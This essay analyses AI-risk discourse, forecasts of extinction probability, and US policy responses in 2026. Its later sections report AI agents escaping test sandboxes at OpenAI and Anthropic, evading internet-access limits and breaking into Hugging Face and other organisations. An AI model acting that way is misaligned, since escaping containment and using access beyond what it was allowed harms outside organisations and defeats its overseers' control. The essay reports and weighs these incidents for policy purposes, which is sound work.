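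Some writers define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. The definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so it would also cover a strong reaction to a technology that really was dangerous. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly. Their four warning signs are religious language, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. Religious language and film allusions are weak evidence of whether a writer is right. Failure to mention drawbacks is a fault, and it matters most for drastic proposals. One of their examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international ban. Someone can reject that proposal and still think the danger is serious.

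The investor Marc Andreessen called fear of AI a moral panic in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In another post, *Availability Cascades*, which doesn't mention AI, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory the most important idea he has met in 20 years. He thinks people get worked up about whatever topic is in front of them when a cascade begins, but that nobody can judge a topic's importance from the size of the cascade. By his reasoning, fear of AI could have spread this way and still be justified. He also says that start-up founders try to set off cascades about their products, so enthusiasm for AI could be one too.

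*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) explains how the availability heuristic could lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI risk. People who keep seeing headlines about extinction may come to expect it whatever the evidence, while those who keep hearing companies call their products safe may believe that instead. People may also underestimate the chance of an event that wipes out humanity because nobody can remember one. The paper reviews research on other subjects and proposes experiments on AI without running them, so it can't show which effect is larger.

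Price wrote his paper on catastrophic risk because he thought commentators on AI were overlooking how improbable a disaster must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone who calls the fear a panic would still need an argument about the AI systems themselves to show that a disaster is that improbable.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a more careful objection. They argue that governments should not base policy on any published probability of extinction from AI, because there are only three ways to justify such a number and all of them fail:

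1. **Induction** uses the record of similar events, as an insurer does with drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.
2. **Deduction** uses a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how large an impact would darken the sky. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and politics.
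3. **Subjective judgement** asks the public to trust a forecaster who can't fully explain her number. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers guesses, and point out that they differ by factors of 100 or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence of whether she exaggerates rare risks. Suppose Fay always gives the true probability of an event, and Greg does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Fay and Greg differ on only one event in 100. On those events, Fay's logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened) is better by about 0.01 on average, so her overall lead is about 0.0001 per event. Luck makes a single score vary by about 0.3, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that Fay is better. Under the Brier score, another common rule,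 it would take around a trillion.

The conclusion that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration goes too far, because it rests on an example with very few rare events. Suppose Fay and Greg instead forecast 1,000 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Greg, who gives each event a 1% chance, expects ten of them to happen, but probably none will. If he were right, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 23,000. So a test made up of rare events can expose his exaggeration. But it would not show how well either of them can judge the risk of extinction from AI, so the lack of comparable events is still a problem.

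Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side. They acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to err on the low side too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Price instead places it on people who want to dismiss the danger. Much of the disagreement stems from where each side places the burden of proof, and the sensible choice depends on the downsides of the proposed measure.

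A reader commented under the essay that if the risk is uncertain, it could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they promise to defend this claim in a later essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident of that. They do want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader reasonably asked whether such policies should also work if the risk is high.

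Another reader argued that a government needs to know the risk both with and without a precaution to judge its value. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would rise if they stopped watching. Better forecasting would not solve this problem for AI, because nobody has defined what "without precautions" would mean when companies already try to make their systems do what customers want.

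### What experts estimate

Many people on both sides of the AI debate deny that AI is a low-probability risk. Campaigners for a halt often think catastrophe is likely, and so do some of the people building the systems. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one-in-four chance of going "really, really badly". The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

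Surveys of experts give lower figures. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of forecasting other questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
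|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% (middle half: 0.25% to 12%) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% (three-quarters said 1% or less) |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at any time | 5% |
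| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes that outcome, at any time | 10% |

The last two rows support Narayanan and Kapoor. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, but the group asked about loss of control gave an estimate twice as high. The surveys also predate the events of 2026. Amodei's figure isn't precisely defined and might include disasters that kill nobody.

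These disagreements matter much less for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Suppose that requiring companies to report incidents costs $100 million a year and removes 1% of the risk of extinction. At the illustrative $10 million per death prevented, and counting only the 340 million people in the United States, the benefits exceed the cost if the yearly risk is above one in 340,000, or about 0.02% by 2100. The superforecasters' median is about 17 times that. For a halt that cost $1 trillion a year and removed half the risk, the yearly risk would have to be above one in 1,700, or about 4% by 2100. Both groups' medians for extinction are below that, but more than a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates above it. I invented the costs and effects, and the thresholds would be lower if I also counted people in other countries and future generations. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection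 is strong against a halt and weak against incident reporting.

### Writing rules before or after an incident

Anthropic argued in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, that governments should act within 18 months. It thought that narrow rules written in time could reduce the danger without holding back useful AI, and that waiting would lead to hasty rules that failed on both counts. It wanted companies to publish their safety policies and to have good reasons to follow them. Anthropic already had such a policy, so the rules would have been less of a burden for it than for some of its rivals. But its argument about waiting also fits cases unrelated to AI, such as the rushed antiterrorism measures after TWA Flight 800 exploded.

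Rules written early can also leave gaps. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them before the law passed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

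Governments can avoid part of this problem by preparing procedures early and leaving detailed standards until later. A duty to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a power to order a temporary halt would be useful against many dangers, while a list of forbidden capabilities requires much better foresight.

### Whether a warning incident would help

Some people expect a *warning incident*, a limited harm or near miss taken as evidence that a much larger one is possible, to persuade governments to act on AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He argued that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19 killed millions, they would not manage the harder task of coordinating on AI.

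The United States has been slow to restrict that research and has not finished doing so, which partly supports his view. But the origin of the pandemic is still disputed, whereas investigators can often establish which AI system caused an incident.

Birkland found that an event matters more when an organised group is ready to use it, which supports the hopeful view. There are now many such groups for AI. One of them, Irreplaceable, began campaigning in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that opposition to regulation would collapse dramatically once it began to break.

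A warning incident can also mislead people into thinking the safeguards work if a company contains it quickly, much as 24 safe shuttle flights reassured NASA's managers. A plan that relies on a warning works only if a small disaster comes before a large one, which nobody can guarantee.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Anthropic later announced that its models had also got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

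Within two days, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government restrict or shut down risky AI systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a response to the breach.

The companies took longer. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI after another agent got around limits on its internet access.

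Two investigations became public in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry.

Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. President Trump disagreed, and by 14 September he had rejected guardrails. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His main reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), was fear that China would gain an advantage.

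On 29 September, however, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October, a new White House task force told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

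The task force met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Their boards will "aim" to review compliance by the same date.

### What the incidents prompted

Several measures that look like responses to the July breach began before it. California and New York had passed laws on the most advanced AI models in 2025, and Illinois signed an AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, before anyone knew of the breach. Axios reported that the FTC investigation also began before OpenAI's disclosure.

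| Measure | When it began | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | 2025 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI | Draft in June 2026 | Became a bill after the breach |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | None |
| FTC investigation | Before 21 July 2026 | None at the start |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Direct response |
| Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | August and September 2026 | Direct response |
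| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Followed the incidents and the companies' calls to slow down |
| House AI safety caucus | 19 November 2026 | Founders cite the incidents |

The AI safety caucus is a group of House members who want to write AI safety laws and question developers soon after an incident. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Its founders said the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that Congress needed to understand the risks better.

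Other events increased the pressure. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that three senators were working on a bipartisan bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned in alarm. A resignation is some evidence of what insiders believe, but a break-in is much better evidence of what the systems can do. In early December, hearings about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China added to the sense of urgency, although they had little to do with losing control of AI.

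The midterm elections on 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, may have changed more than any incident. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question doesn't separate fear of dangerous AI from annoyance about electricity bills. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

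The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state AI rules for three years. In November, its Democratic sponsor proposed letting states keep stronger rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that she was considering going ahead without her Republican co-author. Incidents, an election and a change in public mood all came between the two versions, so we can't attribute the shift to the breach alone.

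By early December, Congress had several serious bills but had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI. This resembles what Luca and colleagues found after mass shootings, when the number of bills rose more reliably than the number of stricter laws.

### Public opinion before and after

Americans were already worried about AI before July. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of people surveyed from 22 to 28 June were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came before 2024. In the June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

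Pollsters asked different questions after the incidents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the September Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% wanted independent safety standards. We can't tell from these figures how much the breach changed opinion, because no pollster had asked the same question just before it. The September polls also followed weeks of news about the resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

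The nearest thing to a repeated poll question compares 2023 with September 2026. Over that period, the share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The summer's incidents may have contributed to the rise among liberals, but conservatives lived through them too and were no more worried than in 2023. That fits Kahan and colleagues' view that people's politics shape how they judge a risk. Frey and Kirk found a similar split between the parties after mass shootings.

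Other polls differ on the size of the partisan gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey from the same week, reported that views did not closely follow party.

Some of the public's beliefs look like overreaction. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents to a mid-September Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Even the upper quarter of AI experts in the 2022 tournament started at a probability of only 12%. But the policies people wanted were more moderate than that belief suggests. In the same poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because people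 wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota interviewed about the Associated Press-NORC poll, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues would count as a sign of technopanic, but his fear for his job doesn't depend on anything like the film happening.

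### What the incidents revealed

Nobody at OpenAI should have been surprised that its models could hack. The breach began in a test that prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks, and people run such a test only if they suspect the attacks might succeed. Because the models were prompted to attack, the breach is weak evidence that AI systems attack people without prompting.

The breach revealed that leading developers could not reliably contain their own tests. Like the Fukushima accident, it gives outsiders a reason to doubt other assurances from the same source. Anthropic's disclosure strengthened the point by showing that the problem was not confined to one company. According to Anadolu Agency, some of Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, so the lack of reported incidents in the spring had been misleading.

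How much July's breach should change someone's mind depends on which claim she is considering. Suppose an outsider had thought there was a 30% chance that developers could not contain their tests, and that such a breach was ten times as likely if they couldn't. She should now be about 81% sure that developers can't contain their tests. Suppose she had also put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and thought such a breach had a 90% chance of happening by now if the world was heading for extinction and a 60% chance otherwise. Her estimate of extinction should rise only to about 1.5%. On these illustrative numbers, the breach could justify an urgent review of testing while barely changing her estimate of extinction risk.

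Companies probably searched their records harder after July, so the cluster of later disclosures doesn't prove that breaches were becoming more common.

The company pauses were a reasonable response to this evidence. If other test environments had the same weakness, the danger was higher than usual until someone fixed it. A pause of a few weeks is also easy to reverse. Permanent laws need a justification that would have held even before the breach. Incident reporting has one, based on the break-even figures above.

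### How well the new rules fit

The AI Kill Switch Act is evidence for Anthropic's warning about hasty rules. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The July breach began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the reporting rule would probably not have applied to the event that inspired the bill.

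The bill also covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and it earned at least $500 million the year before. If "system" means a particular model, the law would not cover a new model until the year after it first earned that much, and by then its developer may have replaced it. Congress can still fix these definitions, because the bill has not left committee.

Older rules have a similar gap. California's 2025 law requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, so a break-in that harms only computer systems may fall outside that provision.

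Bills written later in the year seem to fit the danger better. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two proposals from early December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally, and would let officials limit how fast companies make their models more capable. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Its rules on internal use come closer to covering the July breach, but that breach happened during testing, so a law that requires more tests also needs strict rules for containing them.

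The voluntary accord addresses the problem more directly than the Kill Switch Act does. The companies are supposed to announce by the end of December how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to other computer systems, but no law compels them to comply.

The SAFE AI Act would be binding and would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a dangerous system almost at once. Most of its other rules would take effect 18 months after it passed, which Hashim considers far too slow. Anthropic said in October 2024 that governments had 18 months to write rules, and the breach at Hugging Face came less than three months after that period ended.
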